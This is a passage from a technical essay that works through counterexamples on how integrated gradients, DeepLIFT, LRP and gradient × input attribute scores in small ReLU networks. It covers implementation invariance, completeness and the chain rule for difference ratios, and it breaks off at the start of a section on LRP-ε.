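Integrated gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), whose points are (3α, α). In f, the output unit's pre-activation along this line is 3α − 1 − α = 2α − 1, which is positive only when α is greater than ½. For the first half of the line, both derivatives are therefore 0. For the second half, they are 1 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The averages are ½ and −½, and multiplying by the changes in the features gives

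x₁: 3 · ½ = 1.5

x₂: 1 · (−½) = −0.5

In g, the first hidden unit switches on at α = ⅓, but its activation is smaller than the second's until α = ½. The output therefore starts to rise at the same point as in f, with the same derivatives, and the scores are again 1.5 and −0.5.

The DeepLIFT scores are those of the method's 2016 version, in which Shrikumar and colleagues run the network on both the input and the baseline and record every activation. For a weighted sum, each input's multiplier is its weight, and for a nonlinearity, the multiplier is the change in its output between the two runs divided by the change in its input.

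In f, each hidden unit's output rises by as much as its input, from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 1, so both ratios are 1. The output unit's pre-activation rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so its ratio is ½. Multiplying along each route gives

x₁: 3 · 1 · 1 · ½ = 1.5

x₂: 1 · 1 · (−1) · ½ = −0.5

In g, the first hidden unit's pre-activation rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its ratio is ⅔. The output unit goes from 0 to 1 both before and after its ReLU, so its ratio is 1. The scores become

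x₁: 3 · ⅔ · 1 · 1 = 2

x₂: 1 · 1 · (−1) · 1 = −1

In each network, one ReLU has a ratio below 1 because part of the step from baseline to input falls on its flat side. In f, this is the output unit. Both features pass through it, so it halves both scores. In g, it is the first hidden unit, which only x₁ passes through, so the score of x₂ isn't reduced.

The result for LRP depends on how it treats the biases. The critics cite *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), which leaves the bias out of the denominator. With this version and a negligible stabiliser, we get the published scores.

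The output unit's relevance is 1 in both networks. In f, its contributions are 3 and −1, which add up to 2 without the bias. The output unit therefore passes 3/2 · 1 = 1.5 to the first hidden unit and −1/2 · 1 = −0.5 to the second. Each hidden unit passes all its relevance to its only input, so the input scores are 1.5 and −0.5. In g, the first hidden activation is 2, so the contributions are 2 and −1. They add up to 1, so the output unit passes 2 and −1 to the hidden units. The first hidden unit has a bias of −1, but the rule leaves out this bias and x₁ gets the full 2.

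The table shows these scores alongside those from two other methods. Occlusion sets one feature to zero at a time and measures how much the output changes.

| Method | Scores on f | Scores on g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT (2016) | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| LRP, biases left out | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
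| Occlusion | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 0 |

Implementation invariance is easy to achieve on its own. Any method that uses only the network's outputs has it automatically, and so does any method that uses only derivatives with respect to the inputs. The difficulty is to combine it with completeness, and in this table only integrated gradients does so. (The paper also cites a theorem about which methods satisfy both along with two further axioms.)

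The critics speak of two parameter settings, but f and g are the ends of a continuous range. For any s between 0 and 1, we can move a part s of the bias into the first hidden unit and leave the rest in the output unit:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − s) − (1 − s) − ReLU(x₂))

This is still the same function, by the same two cases as before. DeepLIFT and LRP without biases give (3 − s)/(2 − s) to x₁ and −1/(2 − s) to x₂. With s = ½, the scores are about 1.67 and −0.67. The prediction error is the same for every s, so minimizing it doesn't favor any particular value. This makes the critics' worry about training more plausible than a single hand-built pair would suggest, at least for these two methods.

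### The counterexample and the reason given for it

The paper claims that LRP and DeepLIFT break implementation invariance. It also makes the separate claim that they do so because the chain rule fails for difference ratios.

The counterexample proves the first claim for the versions it uses, because one pair of equivalent networks with different scores is enough and the arithmetic above confirms the scores. It doesn't prove the claim for every method called LRP or DeepLIFT. LRP-0 gives f and g identical scores when the biases are included in the denominator. Shrikumar and colleagues used that convention in 2016 when they showed that LRP reduces to gradient × input for piecewise linear activations, so two of the papers the critics cite use the name LRP for different computations.

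DeepLIFT also has a version that gives f and g the same scores. It uses a rule called RevealCancel, which Shrikumar and colleagues added in their 2017 paper. The rule treats the positive and negative parts of the change in a pre-activation separately, and averages the effect of adding each part alone and adding it after the other. In f, the output unit starts at −1, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. Adding 3 alone raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding it after the −1 raises the output from 0 to 1, so the average is 1.5. In g, the unit starts at 0 and the positive part is 2. The output again rises to 2 or to 1, depending on the order, so the average is also 1.5. The negative part gets −0.5 in both networks. This pair is therefore not evidence against RevealCancel, though the rule may still fail on some other pair.

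Later papers add to the first claim. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) constructs a violation for the z+ rule in VGG19, a large image network. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* cites the 2017 paper, among others, as showing that LRP is not implementation invariant at ReLU layers. The 2017 example shows this only if the denominator omits the biases.

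The second claim came later than the first. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) argued that attributions should depend on what a network computes, not on how it is built. They gave a counterexample in which LRP, DeepLIFT and two other methods produced different scores for equivalent networks at the input (1, 1). They did not connect this to the chain rule. They described LRP as relying on local gradients at each nonlinearity, and only DeepLIFT as measuring a deviation from a baseline. By 2017, they had put LRP among the methods that use discrete gradients and had added the inequality.

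The 2017 paper introduces the chain-rule argument as "intuition" for why the two methods fail, but a few lines later it uses "therefore" to infer the failure from the inequality. The counterexample can't support that inference, because the inequality describes a single route from one input through one intermediate quantity to one output. In f and g, two inputs on separate routes meet in the output unit, and the scores differ because the reduced ratio applies to both routes in one network and to only one in the other. Testing whether difference ratios break the chain rule requires putting numbers into the inequality itself.

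## Does the chain rule fail for difference ratios?

Suppose g goes from 1 to 3, h = g², and f = ReLU(h − 5). Then h goes from 1 to 9 and f goes from 0 to 4. The ratio from g to f is 4/2 = 2. The ratio from g to h is 8/2 = 4 and the ratio from h to f is 4/8 = ½, so their product is also 2.

The two sides of the inequality printed in Sundararajan and colleagues are always equal for single numbers with no zero differences, so the inequality is false in that case. On the right side, the change in h is the denominator of one fraction and the numerator of the other, so it cancels and leaves the left side. Taking the limit as the steps shrink to zero gives the ordinary chain rule.

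A zero change in h leaves one ratio undefined, but this is a minor problem. If f depends on g only through h, then f hasn't changed either, and the direct ratio is 0. The product is also 0, whatever finite number replaces the undefined ratio. DeepLIFT uses the derivative when a unit is close to its baseline value.

The ratios cancel only if they all run between the same two points. In DeepLIFT they do, because one run on the baseline input supplies all the starting values. LRP-0 measures each unit from zero, and in a network with biases those zeros may not all come from the same input. In the earlier example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the hidden unit's pre-activation at x = 0 is 1, rather than the zero that LRP-0 measures from. The direct ratio from x = 0 to x = 2 is ½, but LRP-0's ratios multiply to 0. Mismatched end points can therefore make LRP-0 miss the direct ratio even when the network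 has a single input variable.

There appears to be no published check of the inequality, but the claim is repeated in lecture slides from the University of Cambridge, which give the failure of the chain rule as the reason LRP and DeepLIFT violate implementation invariance. The criticism can be read as correct only if the network has more than one input.

### Two end points don't fix the shares

If a network has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal the whole change in the output. DeepLIFT therefore gives the input the same score in every equivalent network, regardless of the number of hidden units and paths.

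Now let the output be the product g₁ · g₂, and let the inputs go from (0, 0) to (2, 3). The output rises from 0 to 6. Dividing this change by the change in g₁ gives 3, and dividing it by the change in g₂ gives 2. Multiplying each ratio by its own input's change assigns 6 to each input, for a total of 12, which counts the output's change twice.

We could raise the inputs one at a time instead. Raising g₁ first doesn't change the output, because g₂ is still 0, and raising g₂ then adds 6. The shares are then 0 and 6, and the opposite order gives 6 and 0. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together along a straight line and averages the derivatives, which gives 3 and 3. All three splits add up to 6, and the values at the two end points don't determine which one to use.

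Derivatives avoid this problem because they describe tiny steps. In general, the change in a product is

Δ(g₁g₂) = g₂ · Δg₁ + g₁ · Δg₂ + Δg₁ · Δg₂

where g₁ and g₂ on the right are the starting values. The first term clearly belongs to g₁ and the second to g₂, but the third belongs to both. If we start at (2, 3) and raise each input by 0.001, the terms are 0.003, 0.002 and 0.000001. The shared term is negligible, and it vanishes in the limit. If we start at (0, 0) and go to (2, 3), the first two terms are 0 and the shared term is the whole 6.

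How to split the shared term is a choice. In the 2016 paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues give half to each input, which again yields 3 and 3. They call the resulting multipliers "viable choices", which is an appropriately modest claim. For a single product, halving the shared term always gives the same scores as integrated gradients.

The ordinary derivative doesn't work as a rule for splitting the output change among inputs when the steps are large. Ancona and colleagues note that their formulation of DeepLIFT is not complete for the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂). They give no numbers, so we use the input (2, 3) and a baseline of zeros. The output rises from 0 to 1 · 3 = 3. The ReLUs have ratios of ½ and 1, and the derivatives of the product with respect to its two factors are 3 and 1. The scores are 2 · ½ · 3 = 3 for x₁ and 3 · 1 · 1 = 3 for x₂, so they sum to 6, twice the actual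 change. Halving the term shared by both scores gives 1.5 and 1.5, which is complete but differs from the 2.25 and 0.75 that integrated gradients gives.

The same disagreement arises without multiplication. The function min(x₁, x₂) rises from 0 to 1 between (0, 0) and (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller input all along the straight line between these points. Averaging over the two orders of raising the inputs gives each input ½. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this case and find it somewhat subjective to prefer one result to the other. Shrikumar and colleagues regard giving all the credit to x₁ as misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum, and designed RevealCancel to give each input ½.

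A backward method needs a splitting rule at every node where inputs interact, and a rule that looks reasonable at one node may give inconsistent results across several. For example, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* shows that in a product of three factors, splitting equally at each multiplication gives shares that depend on the order of multiplication.

### DeepLIFT and its chain rule for multipliers

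DeepLIFT makes these choices explicit in its multipliers. In symbols, the multiplier from a unit x to a target t is

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

where C(x, t) is the contribution of x to t, and Δx is the change in x from its reference activation, the value it has on the baseline input. With several inputs, the numerator is only the part of Δt that a rule has assigned to x. The multiplier is therefore a ratio of two observed changes only when x is the sole input.

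A nonlinearity such as ReLU has only one input, so its multiplier is the ratio Δy/Δx. The 2017 paper calls this the Rescale rule. For example, if a ReLU has a bias of −10 and its input rises from 0 to 11, its output rises from 0 to 1. The multiplier is therefore 1/11, and the input's contribution is 11 · 1/11 = 1. Gradient × input would assign 11 to the input and −10 to the bias.

For an input xᵢ, a hidden layer of units yⱼ and an output z, the chain rule for multipliers is

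m(xᵢ, z) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z)

Shrikumar and colleagues introduce it as a definition. The proof that it keeps the total correct is one line:

Σᵢ Δxᵢ · Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, z) = Σⱼ Δyⱼ · m(yⱼ, z) = Δz

The first step swaps the order of the sums and uses the fact that the contributions to each yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ. The second step does the same one layer higher.

The 2016 paper derives the formula from an assumption it calls linear composition. If x accounts for a third of the change in y, then x is assigned a third of y's contribution to the output. This is a reasonable convention, and LRP shares relevance in much the same way. But it may be inaccurate, because x may have supplied its part of the change while the next unit was off, when that part had no effect on the output.

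Later descriptions still use the vocabulary of derivatives. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) states that the multipliers fulfil a chain rule, which it uses to justify computing them layer by layer. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) describes DeepLIFT as backpropagating finite differences the way one backpropagates infinitesimal ones. Both descriptions are correct about the procedure, but the critics object to its result.

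### Two meanings of "obeying the chain rule"

DeepLIFT and LRP-0 both satisfy the chain rule in the sense that they compose local factors along the network. This guarantees very little, because the formula only describes how to combine the factors, which could be any numbers, even random ones.

In the critics' sense, a chain rule must produce a result that matches a quantity defined by the whole function alone, as it does for derivatives. With several inputs, DeepLIFT's multiplier has no such independent definition. Composition defines the multiplier from x₁ to y, so we can't check whether composition gives the right value.

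Ancona and colleagues use both meanings of "chain rule" in one paper. Their proof that LRP-ε is a modified gradient relies on a chain rule for that modified gradient, and there the term means composition. When they write that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients, they mean agreement with the average derivative of the whole function. That claim is true, and it is the criticism Sundararajan and colleagues needed.

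### Why one nonlinear layer is safe and two are not

Consider a network with one layer of nonlinear units and a weighted sum on top. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline to its actual value, each unit's pre-activation moves from its reference value z⁰ to its final value z at a constant rate. The average slope of the unit along the way is then

∫₀¹ φ′(z⁰ + α(z − z⁰)) dα = (φ(z) − φ(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰)

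which is the ratio that the Rescale rule uses. All the other factors are constant weights, and constants pass through an average unchanged. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule therefore gives exactly the same scores as integrated gradients.

We can check this on the small network from the beginning, where the input was (1, 2) and integrated gradients gave 2.5 and 8.5. The first hidden unit's pre-activation goes from −1 to 3 and its output from 0 to 3, so its ratio is ¾. The second unit is on throughout and has a ratio of 1. The DeepLIFT scores are

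x₁: 1 · (3 · ¾ · 2 + (−2) · 1 · 1) = 2.5

x₂: 2 · (3 · ¾ · 1 + (−2) · 1 · (−1)) = 8.5

Two networks of this kind that compute the same function therefore get the same DeepLIFT scores for the same baseline. A counterexample needs at least two nonlinear layers.

In the critics' networks f and g, the input goes from (0, 0) to (3, 1), and the output is a ReLU applied to the first hidden activation minus the second. In network g, the first hidden unit is ReLU(x₁ − 1). The derivative of the output with respect to x₁ is the product of the slopes of these two ReLUs, which become nonzero at different points on the path. The 2017 paper doesn't include the following calculation. Position on the path runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

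| Position on the path | Slope of first hidden unit | Slope of output unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to ⅓ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓ to ½ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½ to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the path | ⅔ | ½ | ½ |
| DeepLIFT's ratios | ⅔ | 1 | ⅔ |

Integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point and then averages the products, which gives ½ and a score of 3 · ½ = 1.5. DeepLIFT computes one ratio per unit and then multiplies the ratios, which gives ⅔ · 1 = ⅔ and a score of 3 · ⅔ = 2. Averaging each slope over the path before multiplying gives ⅔ · ½ = ⅓, which also differs from integrated gradients' ½ because the average of a product does not generally equal the product of the averages.

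The table also shows a difference at the output unit alone, where DeepLIFT has 1 and the path average is ½. DeepLIFT uses only the end points, where the unit's pre-activation is 0 and 1. If the pre-activation rose steadily between them, the unit would be on all the way and its average slope would also be 1. Instead, the pre-activation first falls to −⅓, because x₂ starts to lower it at once while x₁ has no effect until x₁ passes 1. It gets back to 0 only halfway along the path, so the unit is off for the first half and its average slope is ½.

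So the error comes from treating every layer's inputs as if they moved in a straight line. The network's own inputs do, but the two hidden activations in network g go from (0, 0) to (0, ⅓), then change direction and go to (2, 1). In network f, where the bias is at the output unit, both hidden units stay on throughout, and their activations go straight from (0, 0) to (3, 1). Only the output unit acts nonlinearly along this path, so network f behaves like a network with one nonlinear layer. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients both give 1.5 and −0.5 for network f.

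Checking completeness can't reveal the error in network g. Relative to integrated gradients, the score of x₁ is 0.5 too high and the score of x₂ is 0.5 too low, so the deviations cancel in the sum.

We can remove the discrepancy by taking smaller steps. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the Rescale multiplier approaches the derivative as the input approaches the baseline. In network g, we only need to cut the path at ⅓ and ½, run DeepLIFT on each piece with the start of the piece as the baseline, and add up the scores. The first two pieces contribute nothing because the output stays at 0. On the last piece, x₁ rises by 1.5 and x₂ by 0.5, all the ratios are 1, and the scores are 1.5 and −0.5. For a general network, we don't know in advance where to cut, and many small steps would take as much computation as integrated gradients.

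Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, apply the true chain rule along the bent path. They want scores for hidden units, so they multiply the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit by that unit's small change at each point, and then add up the products:

score of unit y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y · dy/dα dα

They prove that this equals total conductance, an earlier measure that sums over all inputs and was hard to compute at scale. In network g, the first hidden unit rises from 0.5 to 2 while the output unit is on, so it gets 1.5. The second rises from 0.5 to 1 and gets −0.5. DeepLIFT gives these units 2 and −1.

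The same paper concedes the critics' point that DeepLIFT is not implementation invariant. It says that DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure to assign scores, and so could give "slightly different results for functionally equivalent networks". In the critics' example, however, the score of x₂ doubles in size, from −0.5 to −1.

The repaired argument still needs that example, because a method that disagrees with integrated gradients could still depend only on the function. Averaging over the orders in which features change, for instance, depends only on the function but treats min(x₁, x₂) differently from integrated gradients. Because the average-derivative chain rule fails, implementation invariance is not guaranteed, and the two networks show that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule violates it.

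### How far apart the methods were in tests

Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on image and text classifiers. For each input, they chose 100 random sets of n features and zeroed each set in turn. They then correlated the changes in the output with the sums of the scores in each set. They repeated this for values of n from one to about 80 per cent of the features and averaged the results over a thousand inputs per dataset. The networks included two architectures for handwritten digits, each with four activation functions, and Inception V3, a large image classifier of the time.

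In these tests, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule closely matched integrated gradients. The two methods no longer matched closely for an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together, on film reviews. The formulation of DeepLIFT used in the tests has no rule for splitting credit between the factors of a product, so this mismatch comes from double counting as well as from composing ratios over several layers.

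All the methods agreed on one of their text models, which had a single hidden layer, so Ancona and colleagues concluded that the model was nearly linear. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients would match even if it weren't, because they are identical for any network with one hidden layer if we explain the score before a final nonlinearity.

Shrikumar and colleagues ran a related test in 2018 on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers. In each of these layers, they took the 10 per cent of units furthest from their reference activations, reset them to those activations, and compared the change in the output with the sum of the units' scores. The table gives the mean absolute errors. For integrated gradients, they used the version for hidden units, with 10 steps.

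| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 457.9 | 255.5 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.2 | 145.7 |

The default is RevealCancel in the fully connected layers and Rescale in the convolutional ones. DeepLIFT with Rescale took about 14 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for integrated gradients, though the researchers note that better batching would speed up integrated gradients.

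The near-equal errors of Rescale and integrated gradients are weaker evidence than they seem. Multiplying the derivative at the input by the difference from the reference did just as well, without any averaging. The slopes that mattered for this test must therefore have changed little between the all-black reference image and the digits. When slopes hardly change, the average of their product is almost equal to the product of the difference ratios, so the test could not have exposed the problem seen in network g. Ancona and colleagues' results cover more networks, but two methods can predict the effect of removing random sets of features equally well and still give individual features different scores.

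## When does LRP follow the chain rule exactly?

LRP-0 follows the chain rule exactly in a ReLU network of any depth, as long as the denominator includes the biases. It then gives the same scores as gradient × input. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, by contrast, can depart from the chain rule once a network has two nonlinear layers.

To see why, follow the relevance along one path, from input xᵢ through hidden unit j to an output y that is a weighted sum plus a bias. LRP-0 starts with relevance y and passes down

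y · (aⱼwⱼ / y) · (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ)

The two y's cancel. If the hidden unit is on, its activation aⱼ equals its pre-activation zⱼ, so these cancel as well and leave

xᵢ · wᵢⱼ · wⱼ

This is the input times the product of the weights on the path, which is what the path contributes to gradient × input. If the hidden unit is off, aⱼ is 0, so the path's relevance is 0. The derivative along the path is also 0, because the ReLU's slope is 0. In a deeper network, each further hidden unit adds one activation and one pre-activation, which cancel in the same way. Summing over all paths from xᵢ to y gives xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ. In the recursion for the factors cⱼ, φ(z)/z equals φ′(z) at every unit, so the recursion is ordinary backpropagation.

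Shrikumar and colleagues published this cancellation in 2016. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* proves the same result by induction over the layers, treating each bias as the weight of an extra unit whose activation is always 1. Ancona and colleagues credit both papers and derive the result as a corollary of their theorem on modified gradients.

Some descriptions of LRP can hide the equality because they tell the programmer to ignore the ReLU and pass its relevance straight through. This gives the same result as multiplying the relevance by the ReLU's derivative, though Shrikumar and colleagues concede that it doesn't look like a derivative. The results match because a unit that is on has slope 1, while a unit that is off has activation 0 and so has already received no relevance from the layer above.

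### What the proof requires

The proof covers any layer that computes weighted sums, including convolutions and average pooling. Skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the layers that follow, also compute weighted sums, as Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) point out in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*.

Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a group, needs its own rule. If LRP sends all the relevance to the largest activation, it matches the derivative, which is 1 for that activation and 0 for the others. Sharing the relevance in proportion to the activations would break this match. For a group with activations 1 and 3 and relevance 3, sending everything to the largest activation gives 0 and 3, while proportional sharing gives 0.75 and 2.25.

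Shrikumar and colleagues state their result for piecewise linear activations in general, which is too broad. For example, a unit that rises with slope 1 from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1 has a ratio φ(z)/z of ½ at z = 2, but a slope of 0. The ratio and slope are equal throughout only if the function is made of two straight pieces that meet at the origin. Hesse and colleagues define this class for a different purpose. It includes ReLU and its variants with a small slope for negative inputs.

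The stabiliser ε has to be negligible. The losses it causes multiply along a path, so at ε = 1, a path through ten units with pre-activations of 5 keeps about 16 per cent of its value. The starting relevance also has to be the score before any final softmax or sigmoid.

Finally, no hidden unit may sit exactly at its kink, and no two activations may tie for the maximum in a pool. It isn't enough that the function as a whole has a derivative. The networks

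y = x + 1

y = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 2

are equal for every x, and their common slope is 1 everywhere. At x = 1, LRP-0 gives x a score of 1 in the first network. In the second network, both hidden units output 0, so x gets 0 and the bias of 2 takes everything. Inputs like this are isolated cases, and elsewhere the two networks agree.

### The critics' networks with the biases included

Gradient × input is implementation invariant, so under the conditions above LRP-0 is too.

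The critics' own example confirms it. The following calculation is not in their paper or in the three papers that prove the equality. The networks are

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

and the input is (3, 1), where both output 1.

In f, the output unit receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the hidden units and has a bias of −1, so its pre-activation is 1. Its relevance is also 1, so it passes 3 and −1 to the hidden units and assigns −1 to its bias. The hidden units have no biases and pass all their relevance to the inputs, so the scores are 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

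In g, the output unit has no bias and passes 2 and −1 to the hidden units. The first hidden unit's pre-activation is 2, the sum of a contribution of 3 from x₁ and a bias of −1. The unit passes 3/2 · 2 = 3 to x₁ and assigns −1/2 · 2 = −1 to its bias. The scores are again 3 and −1.

So the disagreement that Sundararajan and colleagues published disappears. It also disappears for the networks between f and g, which put a part s of the bias in the hidden unit and the rest in the output unit. For every s, the inputs get 3 and −1, the hidden unit's bias gets −s, and the output unit's bias gets −(1 − s).

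Near (3, 1), both networks compute x₁ − x₂ − 1, and the scores are the terms of this formula: 3, −1 and a constant −1. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* points out that, in general, a ReLU network acts as a linear function of the input at hand, and LRP-0 decomposes that function. The constant term depends only on the function, so the biases' total share is the same in equivalent networks. How the biases divide that total depends on the construction, since the −1 is at the output unit in f and at a hidden unit in g.

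General claims about LRP therefore need qualification. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that LRP satisfies sensitivity but not implementation invariance, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* repeats the claim about implementation invariance. But in a ReLU network with biases, LRP-0 satisfies implementation invariance and fails sensitivity.

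### The price

The input scores of 3 and −1 add up to 2, while the output is 1. LRP-0 still conserves relevance if we count the biases, but a heatmap shows only the inputs. Someone who reads the scores as shares of the output would be wrong by a factor of two here and could not tell from the heatmap. Like gradient × input, LRP-0 also violates sensitivity. In the earlier example 1 − ReLU(1 − x), both methods give the only input a score of 0.

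Shrikumar and colleagues give an example from a network trained to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns, but gradient × input misses GATA. The hidden units were PReLUs, which have a learned slope for negative inputs, so the equality applies and LRP-0 should miss GATA as well. This is a single sequence picked by DeepLIFT's developers, so it shows that the problem can occur in practice but not how often.

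Multiplying by the input causes a different problem, because some of the heatmap's sharpness then comes from the image and would be there whatever the network had learned. *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* tests the method on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of added noise, using a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. Without noise, the LRP-0 heatmaps are crisp, partly because the background pixels are 0 and so get a score of 0. The heatmaps get worse as the noise grows, while maps of the plain derivative stay fairly stable. The researchers judged this by eye and call the evaluation preliminary, but the effect of the zero pixels follows directly from the formula.

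*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) mentions the related complaint that gradient × input tends to behave like an edge detector. It suggests that the complaint may carry over to integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, because they behave similarly in deep ReLU networks. The complaint does carry over to LRP-0 with biases, because its scores in these networks are identical to those of gradient × input.

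### Networks without biases

The gap between the scores and the output comes entirely from the biases, so one way to close it is to train a network without biases. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which extends LRP to explain how similar two inputs are, mentions this as a way to get exact conservation. Gradient × input is complete in such a network, and *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), a paper about training, contains a proof.

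Hesse and colleagues show that in such a network, gradient × input equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline. Because the output scales with the input, the derivative is the same at every point on the line from the origin to x. Its average along the line is therefore the derivative at x, and integrated gradients multiplies that average by the input. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP-0 also equals DeepLIFT in such a network if DeepLIFT's baseline is zero. All four methods then give the same scores, which are complete and don't depend on the construction.

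Hesse and colleagues wanted this for training, where a penalty on the attributions can discourage a network from relying on the wrong features. Such a penalty requires new attributions at every training step, and they cite a report that integrated gradients made training thirty times slower. They found that removing the biases reduced accuracy surprisingly little in the two application areas they tried.

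This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing network, because deleting the biases changes the function. Without their biases, f and g both become ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂)), which outputs 2 at (3, 1) instead of 1. The new scores would be complete, but they would describe this function instead of f or g.

### How to blame the bias

Hobson (2022) independently reached the same reduction in *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Hobson sets the biases aside and divides each unit's relevance by its activation, which gives the recursion for cⱼ. In a ReLU network, the methods then differ only in how they treat the biases.

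Hobson argues that LRP goes wrong when a unit's value comes mostly from a large bias, because it scales up tiny inputs to account for that value. Suppose a unit has contributions of 0.01 and −0.009 and a bias of 5, and its relevance equals its activation of 5.001. If we leave the bias out of the denominator, we divide by 0.001, and the inputs receive about 50 and −45. If we include it, the inputs receive 0.01 and −0.009, and the bias receives 5. Hobson blames Bach and colleagues for the fault, but their original formula includes the bias. The criticism applies to the later version that leaves it out.

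Hobson proposes two remedies. The first adds a constant 1 to the input for each bias and passes it up through the network to the layer where that bias is added. The network then formally has no biases, and the relevance they used to absorb goes to the 1s instead. For f and g, this gives scores of 3, −1 and −1, as before. A single shared 1 would also work, but its score would give only the biases' total.

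The second remedy also runs the network on a baseline input. At each nonlinearity, it divides the difference in output between the two runs by the difference in input. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of the differences. This is DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, and it makes the relevances depend on the construction again. Hobson encounters this problem with the maximum, where two ways of computing the same function give different relevances.

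Bach and colleagues' compromise computes the bias's share and then spreads it over the unit's inputs, but it does no better. In f, the output unit's bias has a share of −1, and splitting it evenly between the two hidden units changes their scores from 3 and −1 to 2.5 and −1.5. In g, the −1 is the share of the first hidden unit's bias. That unit has only one input, x₁, which receives all of the −1, so the scores are 2 and −1.

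| Treatment of the biases | Scores on f | Scores on g | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biases keep their share | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 | 2 |
| Left out of the denominator | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Share spread evenly over the inputs | 2.5 and −1.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |
| Difference from a zero baseline | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1 |

Integrated gradients satisfies both invariance and completeness, but each treatment in the table lacks one of them. If the biases keep their −1, the input scores are invariant but don't add up to the output. If the −1 is passed to the inputs instead, the scores depend on which inputs feed into the neuron with the bias, which are both features in f but only x₁ in g.

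## Which LRP rules depend on how a network is built?

The rules people usually combine in deep networks, LRP-ε with z+ or LRP-γ, depend on how the network is built, even if it has no biases or nonlinearities.

Two small networks show this. They are a new example, not one from the LRP literature. The first is

y = x₁

with a second input, x₂, that isn't connected to anything. The second network has two hidden units that simply add up their inputs:

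h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₂

y = h₁ − h₂

Both networks output x₁ for every input. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the hidden units are 4 and 3, and the output is 1.

In the first network, LRP-0, LRP-γ and z+ all give 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. In the second, LRP-0 passes 4 to h₁ and −3 to h₂. Then h₁ passes 1 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, and h₂ passes −3 to x₂, so the scores are again 1 and 0.

The z+ rule gives h₂ no relevance, because h₂ contributes negatively to the output, and passes the whole relevance of 1 to h₁. That unit received 1 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, so x₁ scores 0.25 and x₂ scores 0.75, even though x₂ has no effect on the output.

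LRP-γ raises the weight of h₁ from 1 to 1 + γ and leaves the weight of h₂ at −1, which gives

x₁: (1 + γ) / (1 + 4γ)

x₂: 3γ / (1 + 4γ)

At γ = 0, these are the LRP-0 scores, and as γ grows they approach the z+ scores.

| Rule | Scores on the first network | Scores on the second network |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 0.8 and 0 | 0.75 and 0.04 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 1 and 0 | 0.625 and 0.375 |
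| αβ rule, α = 2, β = 1 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| z+ | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

(For the αβ rule, the table assumes that a unit with no negative contributions shares out its relevance among the positive ones.)

Every unit here is linear, so its difference ratio equals its derivative, and the critics' explanation from 2017 doesn't apply. The problem comes from the signs. In the second network, x₂ reaches the output by two routes, and the chain rule adds their contributions to get 1·1 + (−1)·1 = 0. LRP-0 keeps both routes, so they cancel in the backward pass as they did in the forward pass, but the z+ rule drops the negative route before they can cancel. The positive part of a sum can differ from the sum of the positive parts, so the z+ rule's result depends on which terms the network has already added.

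We can make the error as large as we like. If we replace x₂ with 10x₂ in both hidden units, the output is still x₁, but z+ now assigns only 1/31 (about 0.03) to x₁ and the remaining 0.97 to x₂. LRP-0 still assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

### LRP-ε and the scale of a unit

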